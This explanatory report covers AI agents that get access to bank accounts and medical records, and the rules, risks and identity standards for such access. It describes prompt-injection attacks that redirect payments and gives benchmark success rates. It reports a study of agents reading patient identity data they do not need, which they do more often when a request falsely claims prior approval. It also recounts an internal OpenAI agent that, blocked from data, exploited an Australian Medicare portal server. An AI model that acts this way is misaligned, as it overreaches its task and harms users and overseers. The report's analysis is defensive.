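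A vendor or health information network that commits information blocking can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Hospitals instead lose part of their Medicare payment increase, which the health department estimated in 2024 would cost the median hospital about $394,000. ONC's public portal had received more than 1,000 complaints about information blocking by 2025, most of them against healthcare providers. But the department had not publicly fined any vendor or network when it promised in September 2025 to enforce the rules actively.

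Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* reports that a vendor found to be information blocking could now lose its certification. For a large vendor, that would be a far heavier penalty than a fine, because hospitals need certified software to qualify for federal payments. For the same reason, it is hard to decertify a vendor that serves hundreds of hospitals.

*Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports that, according to ONC, fewer companies may be impeding the flow of records, but some could be doing so often. The data is self-reported by organisations that exchange data among providers, so it provides little evidence about patients' apps.

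### Do the CMS pledges bind anyone?

A hospital, records vendor or health insurer does not have to let a patient's AI agent in. At a White House event on 30 July 2025, CMS launched a health technology framework with promises from more than 60 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple. Lopez, in *OCR Updated HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance*, describes the event as part of the administration's effort to improve data sharing and stop information blocking.

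Data networks pledged to let patients' apps collect records using a verified identity. Some technology companies pledged to build conversational AI assistants that would use those records to help people understand their health and find care. Others promised apps for managing diabetes and obesity, or digital check-in to replace paper forms.

The pledges are voluntary. A patient whose hospital ignores its pledge can't use the pledge to obtain their records, and an AI company that never delivers its assistant faces no penalty. Healthcare Dive reports that CMS has since unveiled a first wave of tools and created an office for health technology. The project's most practical effect may come through the Medicare App Library, a collection of consumer tools. CMS can decide which apps to list, and a listing could persuade hospitals and patients to trust an agent, though it gives the agent no extra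 legal right.

### What hospitals, vendors and patient advocates say

ADA News' *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices’ records access requirements* (2026) reports that the American Dental Association asked the health department in 2021 to consider the administrative and financial burden on small dental offices. The final rule adopted some changes the association supported and kept some requirements it opposed. A strict rule against refusing apps at least spares a two-dentist practice, which has no security team, from having to assess unfamiliar ones.

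Larger organisations emphasise privacy. In 2020 Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, urged hospital leaders to oppose the information-blocking rules, warning that apps could take patients' data without the patients understanding what they had agreed to. The concern has some basis, because a medical record also contains details about relatives who have not agreed to share them.

Vendors can also point to real misuse. Healthcare Dive reports that Epic sued a health information network over alleged misuse of medical records, and that GuardDog Telehealth admitted in the case to improper record sharing. The allegations concern companies that claimed to be treating patients, so they are a strong reason to check who is asking for records but a weaker reason to refuse a patient who has logged in and approved an app.

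Patient advocates reply that the present system already harms people. Kristen Valdes, who founded the aggregator b.well, told an industry conference in November that she had dealt with more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. She described an incident in which systems failed to share information about a treatment that was unsafe for her daughter. Many of the portals ran the same software at different hospitals but required separate accounts, Health Data Management reports. An agent that could read all of them would give a parent in her position help that a single hospital's assistant could not.

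*HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure*, from the data company Innovaccer, urged the government to adopt the AI wording and warned against giving in to vendors that benefit from controlling access. Lisa Bari, Innovaccer's head of public policy, argued at the same conference that the industry is trying to adapt "a system that was built for billing".

Both sides have money at stake. b.well supplied the connections for ChatGPT's health feature at its January launch, and Innovaccer gathers records for AI applications. Epic has announced its own AI assistant for patients, so it stands to gain if other companies' agents have trouble connecting. Valdes's account of the portals is still persuasive, because anyone with a complicated illness faces the same problem whichever company profits from solving it.

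### How this differs from banking

Health law gives patients a right to their records, and a hospital has to justify a refusal. The blocked 2024 banking rule would have taken a similar approach.

Health law also avoids the banking dispute over who counts as a customer's "representative". The new HIPAA rule treats a request through a personal health app as the patient's own, so nobody has to decide whether an AI company is the patient's legal agent.

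Part of the difference comes from the risk of unwanted payments. A leaked diagnosis can be damaging, but it doesn't let anyone take money from the patient's account. The payment risk justifies more caution about agents that move money, but it doesn't explain why a patient can insist on sending an HIV result to an AI assistant while a bank customer has no enforceable right to send it a list of grocery purchases.

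## What goes wrong when agents hold this access?

An agent connected to a bank account or medical record can fail its user in four ways:

- It misunderstands the request. A patient asks for their latest kidney test, and the agent reports last year's.
- It goes beyond the request. A doctor asks it to interpret some laboratory values, and it also looks up the patient's name and address.
- Hostile text steers it. A customer asks it to pay an invoice, and a line hidden in the invoice makes it send the money to a thief.
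- A criminal steals its token or poses as an agent. Software logs in to a bank with a stolen password, and the bank takes it for the customer's own assistant.

Whether an agent misunderstands an instruction or someone steals its token, the bank or hospital may see much the same thing, a valid login followed by an ordinary-looking request. The remedies differ, because a more capable model should misunderstand less often but would not stop someone from using a stolen token.

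### Misreading the record

FHIR spreads a patient's history over many resources, so an agent has to find the right ones before it can answer a question. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used 2,931 real clinical questions to compare agents that called the FHIR API directly with agents that used specialized tools. It found that the agents had trouble both retrieving the data and reasoning about it.

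The best system in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) answered 77% of questions correctly. Its developers consider that well below the standard for clinical use without human checks, because a missed medicine or a misattributed laboratory value could mislead whoever relies on the answer. A commercial assistant may do better, but a patient who gets a wrong answer usually has no sign that it is wrong.

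A misreading does more damage if the agent can also act on it. On a test server, *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives its agents tools to order medicines and tests, book appointments and message patients. An agent with tools like those could order medicine based on a misread record.

### Reading more than the task needs

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often medical agents look up identifying details they don't need. They ran 374,000 trials with five models, nine clinical tasks and 100 synthetic patient records. Some tasks required the patient's identity, and others only clinical information. They planted marker text among the identifying details to detect whether a model fetched them and whether it included them in its answer.

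They also tested four sets of instructions, which ranged from loose to strict about opening identifying details. They worded the request seven ways, including a plain question, an attempt to override the instructions and an unsupported claim that someone had already approved the access.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus made unnecessary lookups in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials under the loosest instructions, depending on the model, and in 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 20.9% to zero, and Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary lookups at any level of strictness. The ranking of the models is rough, because the researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with fewer phrasings and didn't match the models' settings.

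With any restriction in place, the first three models made unnecessary lookups in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the request was plain, but in 43% to 76% when it claimed prior approval. Such claims are most dangerous when the user and the patient are different people, such as a hospital employee curious about a neighbour. The risk is lower when patients use their own agents, because they are entitled to see their own records.

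Another finding does apply to patients' agents. Under the strictest instructions, 48% to 93% of the unnecessary lookups left no trace in the final answer, so a user can't tell from an agent's answer what it has read. The extra lookups also didn't clearly make the answers more complete.

Under the second-strictest instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required. Checking each lookup before it ran worked better. The researchers took the lookups DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest instructions, 1,356 unnecessary and 3,832 necessary, and had a model approve or refuse each one. When DeepSeek checked its own proposals, it approved 12 unnecessary lookups and refused 48 necessary ones. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker, no unnecessary lookups got through and 22 necessary ones failed.

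That is a best case, because the researchers gave the checker the same definition of "necessary" that they had used to label the tasks. When a user asks whether they pay too much for insurance, an assistant has to work out for itself which data it needs to answer.

### How well hostile text works now

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, tested prompt injection against agents with access to a simulated bank account by planting instructions in the material they read. The models in its first results are long out of date. Newer tests include more ambitious thefts. In the finance part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the user doesn't know about the attack, and the attacker can only plant text where the agent will find it. One attack tries to redirect a legitimate payment, and another tries to make the agent sell the customer's entire portfolio and transfer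 the cash to the attacker.

Anthropic publishes success rates for attacks on its own models. The table combines its late 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 with figures VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and figures from The Decoder's July article, *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The last two rows show results from a test by Gray Swan, an outside security firm.

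| Model | Setting | Attacker's attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browsing the web | 100 per test environment | 8.0% of attacks with no added safeguards, 1.4% with the newest ones |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% with no added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% with no added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% with no added safeguards, 57.1% with them |
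| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. According to Anthropic's July safety report on the model, its resistance to injection improved most over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. In June, Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's result on the Gray Swan test, 2.6%, as the best yet, and Opus 5 beat it the next month.

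The computer-screen results are the most relevant to an agent that logs in to a bank with its user's password, because that agent also works by reading pages and clicking. They show that repeated attempts help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time and 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. About a fifth of the targets resisted all 200 attempts, but others were probably easy to compromise, and a real thief can look for those.

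The browser figures for Opus 4.5 count successful attacks as a share of all attacks, so a rate of 1.4% doesn't mean that 98.6% of the test environments withstood an attacker with 100 attempts. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

The result for Opus 5 is much better, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. That figure assumes the scenarios are typical of real attacks, and criminals will write new attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

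Defences built for finance agents have had mixed results. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a safety layer that collects weak warning signs over several steps and weighs them before the agent does anything irreversible. Across 856 test runs, it cut the success rate of emotional manipulation by 43.8 percentage points and that of fabricated documents by 25 points, but raised that of direct injection by 16.7 points. *FinHarness* suggests adding a quick check that rejects blunt attacks immediately. The tests didn't include attackers who knew how the defence worked.

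Many finance tests also use a prepared list of attacks. For *FinVault* (2026), specialists wrote the initial attacks, language models produced variations, and security experts checked them. This method gives broad coverage, but passing the test is easier than withstanding an attacker who changes tactics after each failure.

### Theft and impersonation

Stolen tokens can expose customers' accounts even if the model makes no mistakes. The servers of a popular budgeting assistant might hold tokens for thousands of customers. Unless the banks used the stricter FAPI 2.0 profile, anyone who copied those tokens could read the connected accounts until somebody noticed and revoked the tokens.

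Posing as a customer's agent takes less effort, since a stolen password is enough and banks already have trouble telling agents from people. None of the model tests above measure this risk, because the agent is doing what its operator wants.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The best-documented case of an agent going beyond its task comes from Australia, though no consumer had connected that agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers used an internal agent to study public spending on medicine. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

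The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed the server's files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, the government had also found no evidence of access to personal information, though investigations were continuing.

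OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident "during internal training and evaluation", so the incident provides very little evidence of how often ChatGPT misuses a patient's connected records. But it shows that when an agent can't get the data it is looking for, it may try to get around the obstacle, even if its task is only research.

It also shows how long such conduct can go unnoticed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the Australian agency in charge on 10 September, but staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon.

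The evidence from banking is weaker. Mills's report of agents inside bank accounts relies on unnamed sources and doesn't identify a customer who lost money. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills said that "a lot of" the cases would just be customers sharing a password.

In September a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks were describing possible harms, and they have a commercial interest in controlling how customers pay.

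These reports don't show that losses are rare, either. A customer whose agent pays the wrong person will normally complain to the bank, which has little reason to publicize the complaint. So far, the anonymous reports are good evidence that agents are operating in bank accounts, but they are weak evidence of how much harm the agents do there.

### What a read-only permission prevents

A bank refuses any payment request made with a read-only token, whichever of the four failures led to it. This is a stronger guarantee than any from the model tests because it doesn't depend on what the model does.

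The guarantee covers only requests that use the token. It doesn't restrict an agent that also has the customer's password or a saved card, and it wouldn't have helped in the Medicare case, where the agent got in through a server flaw.

| What could go wrong | Does a read-only token prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent sends money through the bank's API | Yes |
| The agent changes an address at the bank or adds a false entry to a medical record | Yes |
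| Someone uses an account number that the agent has read to collect money over ACH | No |
| The agent gives bad advice after misreading a record | No |
| The agent reads data that the task doesn't require | No, if the token's scope includes that data |
| The agent sends the data to a stranger through another service | No |
| A criminal uses leaked data to deceive the customer | No |

Leaks are the main risk that read-only access leaves open. If an agent can read a customer's transactions and send email, hostile text in a payment's memo line could lead it to email three months of transactions to a stranger. The read-only token wouldn't prevent this because it doesn't restrict email. If the agent couldn't send anything out, the same attack would probably achieve little more than a misleading answer.

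Leaked transaction data also makes fraud easier. A thief could phone the customer, claim to be from the bank, mention the exact amount of last Tuesday's payment to a plumber, and then say that the account is in danger and the money has to be moved. The customer logs in as usual and makes the transfer. The bank sees its own customer on the usual device, and no agent takes part in the payment.

Medical records can support a similar scam, such as a fake bill that lists a real scan with the correct hospital and date. Call centres are another weak point if a bank checks callers by asking about recent transactions, because anyone who has read the account can pass, including an agent with only a read-only token and a way to make phone calls. The token's limits wouldn't apply to what bank staff then agreed to do over the phone.

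### Why nobody can yet say how often this happens

The prompt-injection tests estimate how likely an attack is to work once an agent encounters it. The number of customers affected depends just as much on how often agents encounter attacks, which the tests don't measure. Suppose customers' agents run 10 million sessions a month and 2% of attacks succeed. Two customers a month are affected if one session in 100,000 includes an attack, and 200 are affected if one in 1,000 does.

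To replace those guesses with real numbers, banks and aggregators would have to publish:

- how many accounts have a connected AI agent, and how many sessions those agents run, with password logins counted separately from tokens
- how many payments agents start, and their total value
- how many of those payments customers dispute, and how much money is lost before and after refunds
- which of the four failures caused each loss
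- the same figures for conventional apps and for customers who do their own banking

Without the last item, even an accurate count of losses would be hard to interpret. People send money to the wrong account and fall for scams on their own, so an agent that made fewer of these mistakes than its user would be an improvement.

Aggregators could start counting soonest, because a company such as Plaid knows which of its clients run AI assistants. Banks already count disputes, but they can't reliably count agents that log in with passwords. In health care there is often no disputed payment to count. A patient whose records leaked through an agent might never find out, and the requests would look normal in the hospital's log.

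The cause of each loss would be the hardest thing to establish. If hostile text steers an agent into making a payment, the bank's records may look the same as if the customer had requested the payment. Only the agent's company is likely to have a log of what the agent read just before it paid, so the company would need to share that log with the bank when a customer disputes a payment.

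## Should agents have to identify themselves and prove whom they act for?

Before an agent moves money, a bank has good reason to insist on knowing who runs it and which customer it serves. Existing technology can establish both, though most of the standards behind it are still drafts, and proof of identity doesn't show that an agent understood its user. The case for requiring proof is weaker for agents that only read data through an aggregator or a hospital's API, because the provider already learns most of what it needs from the login and consent steps.

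Attestation, which means verifiable evidence about who is making a request, can support four claims:

- which software is calling
- which company answers for that software
- which consumer it acts for
- what that consumer approved

A password login shows only that the caller knows the password, not who the caller is, whom they act for, or what the consumer agreed to. An ordinary OAuth connection shows more, because the company has registered, the consumer has logged in, and the scope roughly indicates what the consumer agreed to. But the registered company may be an aggregator, one registration can cover several programs, and a scope describes a kind of access, not a task.

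### Which software is calling?

Websites usually recognize automated visitors by their internet address and by the name the software sends with each request. Anyone can copy the name, and many programs run from addresses that belong to the same cloud company. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a digital signature instead:

1. The agent's company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
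2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site and the address of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The bank fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the bank can treat the address as the caller's name, and can log, limit or block its requests.

The bank and the agent's company don't need a prior arrangement. But a valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the request. As Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

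Payments need a signature that covers more than the minimum. Someone who copied a minimal signature could attach it to a different request to the same bank until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of up to 24 hours. The amount and payee are usually in the body of the request, which the signature doesn't cover unless the company adds a digital fingerprint of the body. A bank that relied on signed requests for payments would have to require that fingerprint.

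Signing also works only for companies that want the bank to recognize them. Perplexity chose not to have its browser signal when the Assistant was active, and a criminal with a stolen password has even less reason to sign. A bank can't learn anything about a sender from a missing signature, because most web requests are unsigned. Signatures can help a bank admit agents it knows, but it still has to detect the others the way it does now.

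The proposal is an official draft from a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also maintains OAuth. The current version dates from September 2026 and can still change.

### Which company answers for it?

If a company puts one private key inside an app that millions of people install, somebody will extract it. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, describe a way to give each installed copy its own key and have the company vouch for it:

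1. The copy on the consumer's phone or computer generates its own pair of keys.
2. It sends the public key to the company's server, with evidence that it is a genuine copy. The phone's operating system may supply some of that evidence.
3. The server checks the evidence and signs a statement that contains the app's identifier, the copy's public key and an expiry time.
4. The app sends the statement to the bank, along with a fresh signature made with its own private key.
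5. The bank checks both signatures.

A thief who copies the statement can't use it without the private key. The bank must also tie the app's refresh token to that key, so other software can't use a stolen refresh token.

The bank still has to decide whether to believe the company, because the statement is entirely the company's own account of its software. The draft doesn't specify which companies a bank should trust or how it should find out. The evidence also concerns the app on the device, so if the language model runs on the company's servers, the company could replace it without affecting the attestation.

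This draft is nearly finished. The IETF's OAuth group had reached consensus by October 2026, when the latest version came out, and the draft was waiting for the write-up that comes before wider review.

Certificates are an older way to identify a company, and European banks already depend on them. A licensed payment firm in the EU obtains a digital certificate from a provider that meets EU rules. The certificate contains the firm's name, its licence number, its regulator and the activities it may carry out, such as reading accounts or starting payments. A bank can check all this when the firm connects. A certificate can remain valid after a regulator withdraws the firm's licence, so careful banks also check the public registers. Since Brexit, UK banks have mostly used certificates from the UK's own open banking body.

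American health care has a similar scheme, Unified Data Access Profiles (UDAP), which HL7 has built into a security guide for FHIR. An app's company gets a certificate from an authority that a group of hospitals has agreed to trust. Its software sends a hospital a registration request signed with the certificate's private key. The hospital's server checks that the certificate comes from the trusted authority and has not been revoked, then registers the app automatically. From then on, the app signs its requests for tokens with the same key. UDAP could complete in seconds the identity check that ONC gives records vendors up to ten business days to do. TEFCA, the nationwide exchange network, uses UDAP for FHIR connections.

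These certificates identify companies well, but they don't show whether a language model is choosing the requests. They also name only the company that connects directly to the bank, so if ChatGPT connected to a British bank through TrueLayer, the certificate would name only TrueLayer.

### Which consumer does it act for?

An OAuth token can name both the consumer and the agent. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard since 2020, defines a field called `act`, short for "actor". The token's `sub` (subject) field names the person whose rights are in use, and `act` names whoever is using them. A bank could apply it to an agent as follows:

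1. The consumer logs in at the bank and approves the connection, and the agent's company receives an ordinary token.
2. The company sends that token back to the bank, together with another that identifies the agent.
3. The bank checks both and issues a new token with the consumer in `sub` and the agent in `act`.
4. When the agent makes a request, the bank looks at both names. It might let a customer send $5,000 herself but stop her agent at $200.

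The bank could get the agent's name from the company's registration instead, and many services do. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains why this fails when one registration covers several agents or when the request passes through another company. The draft would add a label for the type of actor, so a bank could tell an AI agent from a person or a conventional program.

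An agent may also hand part of a job to another agent. The 2020 standard lets a token list the earlier agents, but the bank may consider only the consumer and the latest agent in its decision. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for checking the whole chain. Krishnan works at JPMorgan Chase, the bank that has been most vocal about blocking agents.

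The `act` field is a finished standard, but the proposals that adapt it to agents are not. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that consent requests identify the particular agent, which would have helped consumers understand what they were approving. The IETF now lists their draft as inactive. McGuinness's individual proposal was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless he renewed it.

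### What did the consumer approve?

A token can cover hundreds of requests. A mandate covers one purchase, or sets the limits within which an agent may make one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most developed version. According to the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase that the consumer approves in person goes like this:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout, with the items and the price.
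2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model.
3. The consumer reads the details there and approves them, which produces two linked mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the consumer's card or account details. That company checks it and releases what the shop needs to take the payment.
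5. The shop checks that the purchase mandate matches the checkout it sent, collects the money and issues a receipt.

If the consumer won't be present for the purchase, they approve an "open" mandate in advance, with limits such as a maximum price. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so other software can't use it. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase, and the shop and the payment companies check it against the consumer's limits. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes the mandates as a lasting record of consent.

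The record is sometimes weaker than it sounds, because either the consumer or an agent company on an approved list can sign a closed mandate. If the company signs, the bank is relying on the company's word that the consumer agreed.

AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. This rule works only if the agent obeys it, although the rest of AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use checks to prevent attackers from replaying a mandate or exploiting several requests that arrive at once.

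The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies agents to shops with signatures on web requests, much like those Meunier and Major propose, and Visa keeps the directory of approved agents' keys. The protocol mostly shows whose agent is calling. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced with Google in March 2026, is closer to a mandate. It creates a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorized and works with AP2, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

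Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is using AP2 and Mastercard's work as the starting point for its own specifications, which are still being developed by a group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa.

All this was designed for shopping, but AP2 can work with any means of payment, so a bank could accept mandates for bill payments too. However, a mandate protects the consumer only if the company releasing the money asks for one. Someone who has the consumer's account number can still collect money over ACH without a mandate.

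### One bill payment, checked four ways

Suppose Maria asks an agent to pay her gas bill, and her bank accepts all four kinds of proof. On the bank's own screen, she approves an open mandate to pay her gas company up to $100 by Friday. The next day, the agent finds an $84 bill in her email and sends the bank a payment request.

| What the bank checks | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
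| The signature on the web request | Someone with the key published at the agent company's address signed it | Who runs the company, and whether Maria has heard of it |
| The attestation of the app | The company vouches for this copy of its software | Whether the company checks its software properly |
| The token with Maria in `sub` and the agent in `act` | Maria logged in and gave this agent access to her account | Whether she wants this payment |
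| The mandate | Maria approved a payment of up to $100 to the gas company by Friday, and the agent signed for $84 | Whether the bill is genuine, and whether it is the one she meant |

Now suppose the email comes from a thief and contains hidden text saying that the gas company has a new account number. If the mandate includes the company's real account details, the payment fails. If it includes only the company's name, and the bank lets the agent fill in the account number, all four checks succeed and the thief gets $84. The bank can prevent this by taking the account details from its own list of billers.

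Signatures would not catch a simpler mistake. If Maria also pays her mother's gas bill to the same company, the agent may pick the wrong bill. Under AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and then puts together the contents of a mandate, but the specification doesn't cover how it does so. Signatures show where a request came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but an agent that has misunderstood Maria, or that hostile text has manipulated, holds the same keys as one that is working properly.

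The mandate is still the most valuable of the four because it limits how much a mistake can cost. The agent can't use that mandate to send $5,000, whatever it reads in Maria's email.

### The academic case, and the replies

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) made the fullest early argument for requiring agents to prove whom they act for. The paper objects that a user can tell an agent what not to do, and the agent's company can block certain tools, but the service the agent connects to doesn't know about these limits and so can't help enforce them.

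One of their examples is a doctor who uses a text-only agent on a telemedicine site. The agent logs in with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the site gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment that it can't process. It makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the login had declared the agent's limitations, the site could have asked a person to review the video.

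The proposed system uses three tokens. An identity provider, such as the company behind a "sign in with" button, issues one that identifies the user. A second describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets an expiry time and any limits. A bank that trusts the identity provider could then check that a real person had authorized the agent and what it was allowed to do.

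South and colleagues also want users to be able to set limits in plain language. A model would translate "read my checking account but not my savings" into formal rules, the user would review them, and ordinary code would enforce them. The strength of this design is that a manipulated agent can't bypass the code. The weak point is the translation. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the rules, and that prompt injection could make the model write broader rules than the user intended.

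Later work mostly accepts the need for proof but argues that a credential issued at the start isn't enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that delegation also needs rules for keeping an agent within its limits as the work changes. *Provable Authority* proposes checking at each transaction that the agent is still authorized, and reserving the amount against its limit before releasing a single-use credential. Without that reservation, an agent with a $100 limit could make two $80 payments in the same second, because each is under the limit by itself.

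Standards writers disagree about how much of the existing system to rebuild for agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* for applying and extending existing standards, and an IETF group had adopted their draft by September. Diaconu (2026) reports in *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* that a US government cybersecurity centre proposed a demonstration project along the same lines in February. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, told a June meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents, and he is promoting an alternative called AAuth.

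The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, a participant, had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, more than he could read. Others complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. Kasselman warned that replacing the underlying infrastructure could take nearly a decade. Banks have to deal with agents now, so they would do better to start with what already exists, such as certificates and the `act` field.

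### Who decides which agents count?

Whoever decides which signatures a bank accepts also influences which agents its customers can use. The companies shaping these standards have a stake in the result. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and Major works at Google, which has its own agents. FIDO's group on authenticating agents started with chairs from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health. If banks accepted only agents on Visa's list, Visa would decide which agents their customers could use.

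One proposed answer is an open registry, a list of the addresses where agents publish their keys. Meunier and Major point to a companion draft that describes such lists. A site using one would still fetch each key from the agent's own address, so the list's owner couldn't substitute a different key. Several organisations could publish lists, and a bank could use more than one.

Deciding who may join the list is difficult. If anyone can join, membership is not evidence of how a member behaves, but requiring an expensive audit would exclude small developers. The EU leaves this decision to public regulators, who license firms under published criteria. This is slower than using a private list, but a rejected firm can challenge the decision, which a private list may not allow.

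The problem is worse for people who run an agent on their own computer, perhaps to keep their finances private from AI companies. They could sign requests with just a key and a web address, but they would struggle with attestation because they have no company to vouch for them. Looker and colleagues allow an app without a server to vouch for itself, but a bank has little reason to accept that. South and colleagues say self-hosted agents can also use delegation, though they mainly have in mind organisations with their own identity systems.

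A bank could instead let customers register an agent themselves, as they register a new phone. The customer would log in, add the agent's public key and choose what the agent may do. The bank wouldn't know what software was running, but it would know which customer had approved it and could revoke the key at any time. Plaid's free trial accounts already let people do something similar for reading data.

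### Can proof of identity become a way to track people?

Every new identifier gives someone another way to link a person's activities. If an agent uses the same attestation at a bank, a pharmacy and a fertility clinic, the three could compare records and find that they share a customer. Looker and colleagues recommend using a different key and attestation for each service. They also suggest rounding the times in the attestations, because a batch issued in the same second would otherwise be easy to match.

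The identity provider may learn even more. South and colleagues warn that a company such as Google, acting as identity provider, could see which services a person's agent visits and build a profile from that. Looker and colleagues designed attestation so that the company vouching for an app doesn't find out where the app uses that attestation. AP2 requires agents to show a checker only the consumer's limits that it needs to see. These protections depend on how companies build their products, which consumers can't easily check.

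Signatures can also create false confidence, because a valid one doesn't show that an agent is safe. A criminal can publish a key as easily as anyone else, and an honest company's agent can still follow hostile instructions. A bank that sees a valid signature might relax its fraud checks, and a consumer might take "verified agent" to mean "safe agent". Banks should therefore keep checking for unusual payments even when the signature is valid.

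### How much proof, and for what?

The amount of proof should depend on what the agent is about to do. Asking for all four kinds every time would exclude many harmless agents and add little protection when an agent is only reading data. A bank could set its requirements like this:

| What the agent wants to do | What the bank could reasonably ask for |
|---|---|
| Read data through an API | The company's registration and the customer's consent, as for any app |
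| Prepare a payment for the customer to approve | The same, with a token that names the agent |
| Make payments within limits the customer has set | A token that names the agent, a signed mandate, and either an attested app or a key the customer has registered |
| Add a payee, change an address or send a large sum | The customer's own approval on the bank's screen each time |

South and colleagues recommend a similar division, with fixed rules for routine actions and human approval for rare or sensitive ones. They also warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading, so the last row should stay short.

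Hospitals have less freedom to set requirements like these. Under the information-blocking rules, a hospital that demanded extra credentials only from AI apps would need to justify it with a specific security risk. It would have trouble finding one for read-only access by a patient who has already logged in.

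## Should agents get narrower permissions and lower request limits than other apps?

Agents should get narrow permissions and sensible request limits, as should any other program that does the same things. Payment limits in the UK, reading limits in India and request limits in the EU all depend on what a program does, and none has a separate category for AI agents. Limits that applied only to agents would be easy to avoid and would let banks slow down competitors.

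### How the UK limits payments

In the UK, a customer can approve a series of future payments once and set limits on them. These are called variable recurring payments. The current standard, Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), gives each permission these settings:

- the payee's name and account details
- the most an app can send in one payment
- the most it can send in a period, such as a week, a month or a year
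- an expiry date, although the customer can also leave the permission open-ended

The app shows the customer the limits and must let them change any it filled in beforehand. It then sends the customer to the bank, which displays the same limits and carries out its usual security check. After that, the app can make payments while the customer is away. The bank must reject any payment that exceeds the limits or arrives after the customer has revoked the permission.

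The bank enforces the limits, so they still apply even if hostile text steers the agent. The bank may ask the customer to complete an extra check only in exceptional cases, such as suspected fraud.

The open-ended option is a weakness because an agent the customer has forgotten could keep making payments for years. Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)* confirms that a permission has no maximum length. Plaid adds some protection by limiting each permission to five payments per minute and giving each payment a key that stops it from going through twice.

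### How India limits reading

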